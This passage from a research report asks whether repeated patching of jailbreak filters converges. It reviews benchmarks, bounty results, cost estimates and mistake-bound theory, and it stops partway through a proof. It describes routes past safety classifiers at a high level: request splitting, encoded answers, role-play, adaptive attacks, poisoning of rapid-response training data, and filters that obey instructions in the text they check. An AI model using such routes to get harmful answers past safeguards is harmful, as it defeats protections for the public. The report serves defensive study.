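| Embedding filter | A simple statistical rule sorts requests by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning | Large |
| Classifier with examples | Llama Guard stays the same but receives the five most similar known attacks along with each request | Smaller than for the pattern list |
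| Added reminder | A language model writes a short reminder of the target model's principles to attach to requests | Sometimes none |

### Pattern list against classifier

After one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on the variants. If 500 of 1,000 attacks of each type had succeeded before the update, 2 attacks of the same kind and 32 variants would succeed afterwards. Variants would succeed sixteen times as often, but most of the protection would still extend to them.

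With one example per family, the pattern list also cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, even though the harmful requests were new. Many jailbreaks are wrappers that fit around almost any request, so a pattern that matches the wrapper also stops requests that nobody has listed. Such a blocklist entry therefore covers more than a nomenclator entry, which hid only its own word.

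But attackers can change the wrapper, and the patterns lost far more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did. For example, a pattern that looks for long runs of numbers can't match a coded request made of dots and dashes.

The list was also long. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a pattern for every observed or generated example, with up to five attempts at each. Each pattern had to match its attack and none of a set of harmless prompts. With 5,000 to 6,000 examples, this could produce thousands of patterns for just six families, enough to fill a good part of a commercial blocklist.

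The classifier also improved more with the generated examples. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded against it, counting the original attacks and the variants together. With 1,000 examples per family, about 1.3% succeeded, while the success rate against the pattern list only halved. When the researchers had fewer generated examples, they repeated them until the training set was the same size, so the classifier must have gained from the variety of the examples, not just from longer training.

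The quality of the examples mattered less. Switching from the weakest generating model to the strongest reduced attacks on the classifier by about 40%, though not every step up in ability helped. Some examples were poor. One, meant to disguise a request for bomb-making instructions, instead asked how to build a device to warn a neighbourhood of an emergency.

These results come from models that are now old, and the 93.6% depends on which variants the researchers chose, most of which were fairly similar to the originals. Nobody in the experiment adapted to the updated filter, whereas an attacker who had just been blocked could keep changing the attack until it worked.

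### Did the classifier learn the meaning or the disguise?

The obvious explanation for the classifier's advantage is that it can respond to meaning, while patterns describe wording. Llama Guard could already recognise many harmful requests before the experiment, so a few examples may have been enough to teach it to recognise them in an unfamiliar form.

The embedding filter complicates this explanation because it also used a representation of meaning, yet it lost much of its protection on the variants, as the patterns did. The two defences built on Llama Guard kept more of their protection, so prior training in what counts as harmful may matter more than a general representation of meaning. But the embedding model was also far smaller than Llama Guard, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference was responsible.

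A trained filter can also miss a disguised request that it would block in plain words. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on the same 100 harmful requests in four forms. It blocked 72% when they were plainly worded, 50% when they were inside a set of innocent-looking instructions, 20% when they were inside computer code, and 12% when they were in a standard text encoding. The sample was small, but the drops are too large to be chance.

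The retrained classifier in RapidResponseBench may also have learned to block the disguises themselves. A filter that blocked every message in code would stop the Morse variant without decoding it. It would also block a radio amateur's harmless question, but ordinary chatbot requests probably contain very little Morse, so the refusal rate on WildChat would hardly change. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate at its level before retraining. They also took their harmless training examples from WildChat, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why the classifier did so well there.

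Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found a filter with this fault in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. In their test of role-play requests, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the company retrained it on both harmful and harmless role-play, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. A classifier can learn to separate harmful and harmless uses of the same disguise if its training data include both.

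Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built this principle into an automatic system. Their software tries several disguises on each request, harmful or harmless, and stops if one makes the filter give the wrong verdict. The filter then trains on the disguised request with the correct label, and on the plain version. After repeated rounds, it caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across nine tests and let through nearly all the harmless ones in six others. The developer doesn't have to wait for a real break, but the training can only prepare the filter for the kinds of disguise the software produces.

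Unlike a pattern list, a trained filter is also vulnerable to instructions in the text it checks. Llama Guard is itself a language model, and it tended to follow such instructions. Peng and colleagues got one of their six attack families past it only by exploiting this tendency.

### How far six real fixes reached

Sangfor's experience provides a test outside the laboratory. Between April and June 2026, Ming and colleagues used a largely automatic system to update the company's filter against threats that had got past it in customers' traffic. Of the six updates they describe in detail, three dealt with disguises (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols) and three with harmful subjects the filter didn't yet cover, such as help with gambling.

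For each update, staff confirm the threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. If the threat is a disguise, language models work out its rules and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000, about half of them harmless. If it is a new subject, the models write harmful requests about it and harmless ones that look similar. This produces about 4,000 training examples. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.

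It then trains a new filter from scratch on these examples and everything kept from earlier rounds. The company releases this filter if it does well on the new threat and isn't much worse than before on any old one. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand.

The table shows the filter's F1 score on each threat. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

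| Threat, in order of repair | Original filter | Just before its own fix | Just after its own fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

The difference between the first two columns shows how much a threat's score rose from fixes for other threats. For the last five threats, this rise averaged about 7 points, and each threat's own fix then added about 36. The filter improved a little on threats that nobody had worked on yet, but not nearly enough to handle them.

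A fix for one disguise also gave little benefit against others, which is a fairer test than whether practice with classical Chinese helps a filter recognise bad gambling advice. The fix for classical Chinese raised the role-play score by less than 3 points and slightly lowered the score for mathematical symbols. The role-play fix raised the mathematical-symbols score by about 2 points. Since the company trains each version from scratch, differences this small may be due to chance.

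Fixes worked much better on close relatives of the attacks that prompted them. The researchers reproduced a published attack for each of the three disguises and kept it out of the training data. The classical Chinese fix raised the score on its published relative from 75 to 94, the role-play fix from 89 to 98, and the mathematical symbols fix from 77 to 92. This agrees with the results on variants in RapidResponseBench and with *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier comparison of filters, which attributes some filters' failures on new kinds of attack to the narrow range of jailbreaks in their training.

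A developer who retrains a classifier after every break may therefore need roughly one fix per family of attacks, instead of one per prompt. That is much better than a list of exact phrases, but nobody knows how many families there are. The fixes didn't undo one another. Five updates after the first, the score for classical Chinese was still 96, and the filter did about as well on general safety tests as it had at the start.

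The company was testing its own product, mostly on single requests in Chinese and English. Its system also failed on one of the 15 threats that arose in those months, an attack in a language with little written material to learn from. Generating variants only works if the generating model can imitate the attack, and the models that generate the training examples were weak in that language. The examples were therefore poor, and the staff took over after two failures.

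### Noticing a new kind of attack

A developer can only fix a jailbreak it knows about. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack after the model has answered, even if it couldn't stop the answer. They point out that responding after the fact is reasonable when each failure does little damage, but may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a filter could keep catching new attacks without anyone pointing them out. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month and not updated afterwards missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

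The researchers then retrained a copy of the filter every week, using the labels it had assigned to that week's requests as the correct answers. With the threshold set to block one harmless request in a thousand, the retrained copy missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the unchanged filter missed 4.2%. Retraining with human labels did no better. Retraining worked because people were mostly adapting existing jailbreaks, so each week's attacks resembled the previous week's.

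With self-training, any new kind of attack that the filter lets through enters the next round of training labelled as harmless. When the filter started with only one week of human labels, weekly self-training made it slightly worse than leaving it alone, at a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless requests. The self-trained filter also caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that weren't in the collection.

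Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does rather than what it looks like. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the monitor separates the request from the text wrapped around it and tries that wrapper on ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the wrapper is probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks that had mostly escaped the filter. It raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless requests, so the researchers suggest using it to alert staff, not to retrain the filter automatically. They assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade either system.

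Yang and colleagues instead look for prompts unlike anything in the training data and update the filter on those. Their detector caught about 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and the filter typically needed only two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tried this method on Sangfor's threats, it never flagged the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, because both were in ordinary language. The filter therefore never learned to block them.

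A developer can also look for attacks outside its own traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that regularly searches for new research on jailbreaks, summarises each method and adds the summary to a knowledge base. The system also collects example prompts from popular public datasets. A developer could learn of an attack this way before anyone tries it on the developer's model, but only if somebody has published the attack.

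Automatic updating also gives attackers a new target. According to *Rapid Poison*, developers including Anthropic use the rapid-response method in production, and an attacker can corrupt the training data it generates, causing the filter to block harmless requests or miss real jailbreaks. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming each new threat and preparing the examples before the automatic part begins, partly to prevent such tampering.

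## Do breaks become rarer or more expensive over repeated rounds?

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and has published how often they succeeded. The rate of serious breaks per query fell from the first version to the last, but the testers found so few that chance could explain the difference. The evidence that breaks now take more effort is stronger, but it covers only some companies' models and some subjects, and mostly attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

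### A prototype and a public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version. One classifier checked each request, and a second checked the answer as the model produced it and could cut it off partway through. The researchers varied the artificial training examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak disguises. In later tests, more examples and more kinds of variation generally made the filter harder to break, so adding entries did help.

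The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months. To win the full reward of $15,000, a participant had to use a single technique to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine did so for more than six questions.

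In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading more than they defeated the filter. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless. Others obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details to score well.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance is weak evidence of how well a filter that a company could use would hold up. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals only slightly. In February 2025 it invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by its classifiers, this time to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

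Anthropic reports that 339 participants in the challenge got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

Participants therefore broke the public filter within a week, whereas the prototype had survived for two months. But the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. A real attacker, however, can keep trying for longer than a week.

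### Four versions of one filter

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems. The first was a new implementation of the 2025 design, not the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities (more than five of eight questions answered) and, separately, attacks that got answers to all eight.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per million queries | Answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
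|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers had found two gaps in the original design. Some split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it. The second system closed much of this gap by checking the answer together with the request.

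The researchers ran the kind of classifier they already used for requests on the whole exchange, without training a special one, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half. The improvement therefore came from giving the filter more context rather than from adding examples of the new attacks. Scrambling the numbers in a code table similarly made the existing entries harder to solve without adding new ones.

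Context may not explain all of the improvement. The classifier now checking the answers was larger than the one it replaced, and the new system needed 50% more computing power. A larger classifier might have caught more attacks even without seeing the request.

The third system was mainly meant to save money. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about a tenth of them to a stronger one. This design, newer underlying models and other engineering improvements cut the computing cost to less than a fifth of what it had been, while the rate of vulnerabilities stayed the same.

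For the fourth system, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe of the model's internal activity, as Anthropic later did in Fable 5.1. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined their scores. The two tended to make different mistakes, so an attack that got past one could still fail against the other. This version cost about an eighth as much to run as the third.

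All three later systems refused a smaller share of real traffic than the first, although the fourth refused slightly more than the third. Their lower break rates therefore didn't come from refusing more often, which makes these figures much better evidence than the prototype's.

### Could the decline be luck?

The last system's vulnerability rate was about a quarter of the first's, but that rate is based on a single break. At the first system's rate, we would expect 198,000 queries to turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities. The testers found one, and whether that shows the last system was harder to break depends on how often chance alone would produce a result that low.

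Suppose the two systems really were equally hard to break. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in them with 893,000 queries, and 22% of those queries went to the last system. Each vulnerability would then have a 22% chance of turning up there:

- The chance that none of the 14 did is 0.78^14, or about 3%.
- The chance that exactly one did is 14 × 0.22 × 0.78^13, or about 12%.

Together these come to about 15%. Researchers commonly require 5% or less to treat a difference as established, so comparing the first system with the last doesn't show that breaks became rarer.

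Combining the three later systems gives a stronger result. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large between them and the first system about 4.5% of the time. All three checked the whole exchange, so this is some evidence that doing so helped. It is weaker evidence than that figure would normally be, because choosing which systems to combine after seeing the results gives several chances to find an impressive number.

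The counts don't show that the decline continued after that first improvement. At the combined rate of the second and third systems, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in the last one, and chance would produce one or none about half the time. The lack of a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the last system doesn't show a further decline either. The first system had four, but if the last had been just as vulnerable, its testers would still have found none about 37% of the time because they submitted far fewer queries.

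More testing could settle this. If testers had submitted four times as many queries to the last system and found four vulnerabilities, its rate would be the same, but the 15% probability would fall to about 1%.

Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat each vulnerability as a separate event. One talented tester may find several related weaknesses, so whether that person takes part can greatly change the count.

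The testing conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes may have made breaks more likely. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting attacks that answered six or seven, even though these would have counted as high-risk. The model behind the filter changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

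The table also leaves out breaks from outside the bounty programme. Its zero for the third system means that no participant found a universal jailbreak in the time they had. Other experts did find one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The time needed for a break shows no clearer trend. On the first system, testers reported an average of 27 hours for the four jailbreaks that got every question answered. On the second, they reported 100 hours for the only such jailbreak. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours on the third system, and the only one on the fourth took 30 hours.

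A successful tester's hours also understate the effort needed to find a break. The person who broke the fourth system spent 30 hours on it, but all the testers together spent about 1,736. An attacker who can't tell in advance which ideas will work has to allow time for failed attempts. Someone with unusual skill might expect to need far less than 1,736 hours, and an average tester might never succeed.

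### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to estimate the price of breaking each company's model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components of jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and ways of encoding text. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

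The results from July 2026 differed enormously between companies. The lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert attempts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
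| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The estimated minimum cost for the two strongest models depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. More failures would raise the minimum, and a single success would replace it with an estimate of the actual cost.

These prices are for different companies' models at one moment, so they alone can't show whether breaks are becoming more expensive. FAR.AI also tested some older models, with mixed results. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so the test was too easy to show whether the successors had improved.

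The two versions of Grok are more informative. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects they included at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. A company can evidently make progress on one kind of misuse without making its model harder to break in general.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks in biology may be too low. FAR.AI graded the answers with language models, and when its staff checked a sample by hand, they found that the grader had missed 33% of the real successes in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the three-quarters threshold. Across all subjects, the grader missed 24% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so the total count of universal jailbreaks is also more likely to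 be too low than too high.

Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. Reworking familiar techniques was enough to break the two weaker models, as it would be against a strict blocklist.

Strict filters may partly explain Fable 5's good result. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had fixed the June jailbreak but before it relaxed the biology filter in August. A cost of $14,000 or more to break the model is less impressive if honest biologists couldn't use it either.

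The strongest models' results impressed some sceptics, including Gleave, who has worked for a decade on making AI systems resist attack. Until recently, he was fairly pessimistic about effective defences against people trying to cause the greatest possible harm, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him.

But an attacker who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok, and if Grok is capable enough for the purpose, a jailbreak still costs $58 however much Anthropic improves its filter. Economic convergence therefore depends on the cheapest model to jailbreak among those that can do the job. A company can reach it for its own product with little effect on attackers as a group.

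### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took ten minutes, because a publicly known technique worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

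This roughly fortyfold increase is the clearest sign that breaks can become harder to find. But it compares only two unnamed models, which may come from different companies. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Protection also varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers (Davies, 2025), gives five hours as the time to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had concentrated on biology, where they feared the worst consequences and where dangerous requests are often easier to separate from useful ones.

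More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. Without that work, there is no reason to expect the next model to be harder to break just because it is more capable.

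Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which introduced an automated attack. The institute reported that the attack found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Attackers using such an attack still pay for computing and queries, but much less for an expert's time.

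The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over several rounds before its release. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's report on the model, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Penligent doesn't report how many attempts the institute made in each round, so we can't tell from its account whether breaks were becoming rarer.

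FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol in July is consistent with this. FAR.AI tested the released model, after OpenAI's fixes, with a fixed set of attacks, while the institute's experts worked on cyberattacks before release and could develop new techniques. The same model may therefore cost more than $14,000 to break by random search but take the right expert only a few hours.

Making breaks harder can be useful even if the effect is temporary. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. Cheaper models with the same abilities and weaker safeguards will eventually end this delay.

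### What happens when attackers adapt?

FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the target's answers because they cost too much to run at such a large scale. It acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A low success rate for fixed attacks can therefore make a filter look much stronger than it is.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on filters that the researchers had built from openly available models. On a set of especially dangerous requests, an existing attack that didn't adapt to the filters never succeeded, while one the researchers designed for this defence succeeded 71% of the time. The researchers had favoured the defender by letting the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept.

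Other defences have done badly in the same kind of test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published defences they examined.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and both resisted most attacks. According to the study's summary, simple disguises that didn't adapt almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising a prompt. Developers seem to have made real progress against the simple disguises.

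Other tests from 2026 also broke leading models. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that no model completely resisted Cisco's researchers, who got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. The same month, an independent researcher claimed that a single technique worked on all the leading models, but nobody seems to have confirmed it publicly.

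In November the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots that had at first refused to help, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). This is good evidence that breaks had not stopped by autumn 2026. It doesn't show whether they had become rarer, which would require running the same test on earlier models.

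Public reports are also a poor way to count breaks over time, partly because of non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Some people who find a jailbreak may therefore not report it.

In Anthropic's own tests, its autumn models were about as hard to break as Fable 5 but blocked fewer harmless requests. A developer with a better classifier can use it to stop more attacks or to interrupt fewer honest users, and Anthropic seems to have mostly chosen the second. Its filters may therefore have improved in those months even though breaks became neither rarer nor harder to achieve.

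## Under what conditions must repeated patching converge?

Test results can't show that patching must eventually work, but theorems about closely related problems give guarantees under stated assumptions. If attackers keep choosing from a fixed mix of attacks, the rate of new breaks falls towards zero even for a simple list, but it may never fall if they choose wordings that aren't on the list. A filter that learns a general rule can reach the strongest kind of convergence, where mistakes stop altogether, but only under conditions that real filters mostly don't meet.

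### A list against a fixed mix of attacks

Suppose a blocklist starts empty. Each attacker picks an attack at random from the same set, in which some attacks are more popular than others. An attack that isn't on the list succeeds, and the developer then adds it, so the list blocks every exact repeat.

The break rate is then the chance that the next attack is one nobody has used before. If attack number i has probability p_i, the chance that it is still missing from the list after n attacks is (1 − p_i)^n, because all n attackers must have picked something else. Multiplying by p_i gives the chance that the next attacker picks it while it is still missing. Adding this up over the whole menu gives the break rate:

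unseen share after n attacks = sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n

Statisticians call this the missing mass, and Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, note that on average it always tends to zero. The rate depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose p_i falls as 1/i², so that the second most common attack is a quarter as common as the first and the third is a ninth as common. The unseen share is then about 0.69/√n.

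| Attacks so far | Chance that the next attack is new | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 138 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 1,380 |

The rate of breaks tends to zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attacks. Breaks never stop, and the list grows without limit. An attacker who picks attacks at random needs roughly 14 tries to find one that works after the first 100 attacks, and roughly 145 after the first 10,000.

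The guarantee is firmer when the number of possible attacks is small. If there are only N possible attacks, the unseen share after n attacks averages at most N/(2.718 × n) once n is larger than N, however popular each attack is. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of their jailbreaks from 76 prompts on a website where people shared and voted on them. If the popularity of those prompts had been fixed, the unseen share after 3,000 attacks would have averaged below 1%. But new prompts appeared throughout 2023 and displaced the old favourites, so a filter trained on the first month gradually got worse.

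If there are infinitely many possible attacks, the unseen share still approaches zero, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decline a developer expects, some mix of attacks makes the share fall more slowly. The developer therefore cannot predict how large the share will be next year just from knowing that it eventually approaches zero.

The developer can try to estimate the unseen share from its own records, using a method Alan Turing devised while breaking the German Enigma cipher. The estimate, now called Good-Turing, is the number of attacks that have appeared exactly once divided by the total number of attacks. In the example above, about 69 of the first 10,000 attacks would have appeared only once, which correctly gives 0.69%. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), the method is reliable for mixes with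 a long tail of rare attacks, like this one. It fails if, for example, each attack is half as common as the one ranked just above it, and no other method gives a proportionally accurate estimate for every possible mix. A developer who doesn't know what kind of mix it faces can't be sure how far off the estimate is.

### A list against an attacker who avoids it

Someone who wants a forbidden answer has no reason to pick attacks at random. A ten-word request with three interchangeable choices for each word has 3^10 = 59,049 versions with the same meaning. A commercial blocklist with room for 10,000 entries could hold about 17% of them.

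Even an attacker who picked versions at random would find an unlisted one 84% of the time after 10,000 attacks. One who avoids the versions that have already failed succeeds every time until the list contains all 59,049. At one patch a day, listing every version of a single sentence would take 162 years.

A pattern is much more efficient, because one line that gives the three choices for each position covers all 59,049 versions. But if the attacker thinks of a fourth choice for each position, there are 1,048,576 versions, and the pattern covers less than 6% of them, since a single new word is enough to get past it.

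The attacker can also reorder the sentence, lengthen it or put a harmless story around it, so the number of possible wordings is unlimited. However many entries the developer adds, an unblocked wording always remains, and the attacker's success rate stays at 100%. Patching could still converge in the economic sense if each new wording took real work to find, but rewording a sentence takes almost no effort.

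### A filter that learns a rule

A trained filter can do better because training it on one mistake can also correct how it classifies other requests. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied how many mistakes a learner must make when it classifies one case at a time and is told after each whether it was right.

Suppose the developer has a finite set H of candidate rules for separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and one of them is correct. The simplest method is the halving algorithm:

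1. Keep every rule that agrees with all the correct verdicts so far.
2. When a request arrives, let the remaining rules vote, and follow the majority.
3. When the correct verdict is known, discard every rule that voted the other way.

If the filter makes a mistake, at least half the remaining rules voted for the wrong verdict, so the developer discards those rules. The developer never discards the correct rule, so the filter can make at most log2|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules at the start. With 2^30 rules, or just over a billion, it makes at most 30 mistakes, however many requests it receives.

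Suppose experts can rank requests by danger from 1 to 1,024, and the correct rule blocks every request at or above some unknown rank. There are 1,024 possible rules, one for each cut-off. The first request has rank 512. Half the rules would block it, so the vote is tied and the filter lets it through. If it was harmful, the cut-off must be 512 or lower, which leaves 512 rules. A request with rank 256 could cause the next mistake and leave 256 rules. After ten such mistakes, only one rule is left, and the filter is never wrong again. A blocklist that had made the same ten mistakes would block only those ten requests.

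Littlestone's bound holds even if an adversary chooses the requests and their order, so it covers the adaptive attacker who defeats the list. Blocking a harmless request also counts as a mistake, so a filter can't satisfy the bound by refusing everything.

But Littlestone points out that the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes come. An adversary could repeat one easy request for years before sending anything the filter gets wrong. A developer who has seen 29 of the filter's 30 possible mistakes can't tell whether the last one will come tomorrow, in ten years or never, so a long period without breaks doesn't prove that the filter has found the correct rule.

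### How many mistakes can an attacker force?

The number of possible rules can be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn the right one. If exactly one of the 59,049 versions of a sentence is forbidden, there are 59,049 possible rules, and the log2|H| bound allows up to 15 mistakes. But the halving algorithm makes at most one, because it lets every request through until one turns out to be harmful, and that request identifies the rule.

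The exact measure is the Littlestone dimension, the name *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz) gave to Littlestone's optimal mistake bound. An attacker's plan can be drawn as a tree with a request at each fork, where one branch means the request is harmful and the other means it is harmless. If every path down the tree agrees with at least one candidate rule, the attacker can make the filter wrong at every fork, because the opposite of its verdict could still be correct. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree of this kind. Littlestone proved that the best possible filter makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case.

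| What the developer knows in advance | Candidate rules | Mistakes an attacker can force |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of 59,049 wordings is forbidden | 59,049 | 1 |
| There is a cut-off on a scale from 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Any combination of the 59,049 wordings may be forbidden | 2^59,049 | 59,049 |
| There is a cut-off somewhere on a continuous scale | Infinitely many | No limit |

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) gives the general result for the cut-off example, a dimension of log2(n) for n possible positions. A strict blocklist corresponds to the row where any combination of wordings may be forbidden. The verdict on one wording then doesn't help predict the verdict on the next, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise every verdict. A filter generalises only because its developer or its earlier training has already ruled out most of the possible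 ways to divide harmful from harmless.

On a continuous scale, the attacker never runs out of hard cases, because another request can always fit between the most dangerous one known to be harmless and the least dangerous one known to be harmful. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020), neural networks as a class also have infinite Littlestone dimension.

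A real network stores its settings with limited precision, so the number of possible filters is finite, but this doesn't help much. The filter that Ming and colleagues maintain at Sangfor has 1.7 billion settings. At 16 bits each, there are about 2^(27 billion) possible filters, and the halving bound allows about 27 billion mistakes. No computer could take a vote among that many filters, either.

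Haghtalab and colleagues show that the infinite case depends on an attacker who can choose each case exactly. If chance shifts each choice slightly, the learner's guarantees depend on a smaller quantity, the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination, and for a single cut-off it is 1. It is unclear whether this helps against jailbreaks. An attacker controls every character of a prompt, so chance doesn't shift it, but an attacker who can't see the filter's scores may struggle to place prompts precisely at its boundary.

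### Why the gap between harmful and harmless matters

Learning is also easier if no requests lie close to the boundary. The clearest result concerns the perceptron, a simple learning method from the 1950s. It represents each request as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and blocks the request if the sum is positive. When it lets a harmful request through, it adds that request's numbers to the weights, and when it blocks a harmless one, it subtracts them.

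Suppose some ideal set of weights would judge every request correctly. The weights define a flat boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Let γ be the margin, the distance from this boundary to the nearest request, and let R be the largest distance of any request from the point where all the numbers are zero. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof with two steps:

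- Every correction moves the weights at least γ in the ideal direction, so after M mistakes their total length is at least Mγ.
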